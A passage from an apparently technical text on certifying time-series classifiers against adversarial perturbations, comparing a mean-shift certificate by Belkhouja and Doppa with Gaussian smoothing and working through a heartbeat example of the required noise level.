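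A certificate also works without a clean copy of the input, which comparisons between maps often require. Suppose an auditor receives $\tilde{X}$ and certifies its label with a radius of at least $\varepsilon'$. The unknown original lies within $\varepsilon'$ of $\tilde{X}$, so it has the same label, and the attack cannot have changed that label.

It is difficult to obtain a large enough radius. Belkhouja and Doppa distinguish exact methods, which determine whether any harmful perturbation exists but do not scale to large networks, from conservative methods, which either confirm the label or are inconclusive. Their own conservative method classifies many copies of a series with zero-mean Gaussian noise, and many copies with noise whose mean is nonzero in each channel. If the most common label differs between the two sets, the method does not certify the label. Otherwise, it uses the probabilities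 of the two most common labels to bound how far the channel means may shift.

Belkhouja and Doppa state that the label is then safe for every series whose channel means lie within that bound, which is too strong if taken literally. Reversing a SeqComb series in time leaves every channel's mean unchanged but turns two rises into two falls, so an accurate classifier has to give the reversed series a different label. Their proof compares two noise distributions that differ only in their means, so it supports a narrower guarantee about the most common label under noise when a whole channel shifts by a constant. This guarantee does not cover TSEF, which alters different time steps by different amounts.

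Gaussian smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues (2019), covers perturbations of any shape but measures their size by Euclidean distance. The system classifies many noisy copies of a series and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and that label has probability $p$ above one half, the label cannot change within the distance

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p) ,$$

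where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice, the system estimates $p$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

An attacker who uses the whole budget at each of $n$ points moves the series by a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon'\sqrt{n}$. For a heartbeat with 360 samples, a range of 2 millivolts and a budget of 0.2 millivolts, that is about 3.8 millivolts. Even if 99% of the noisy copies received the same label, a certificate covering that distance would need noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 millivolts, nearly as large as the range of the beat. Few classifiers would remain accurate with that much noise. A budget a tenth as large would require a standard deviation of 0.16 millivolts, so this kind of certificate is more realistic for attacks much weaker than those Wang and colleagues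 tested.

With smoothing, the certified label comes from a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the series, so a saliency map of the original classifier on the unaltered series may not explain that label.

An attacker who knows the certified radius can look for series that have a small radius or that the method declines to certify. An attacker who can exceed the assumed budget may move a series so far into the wrong class that the system issues a valid certificate for the wrong label.
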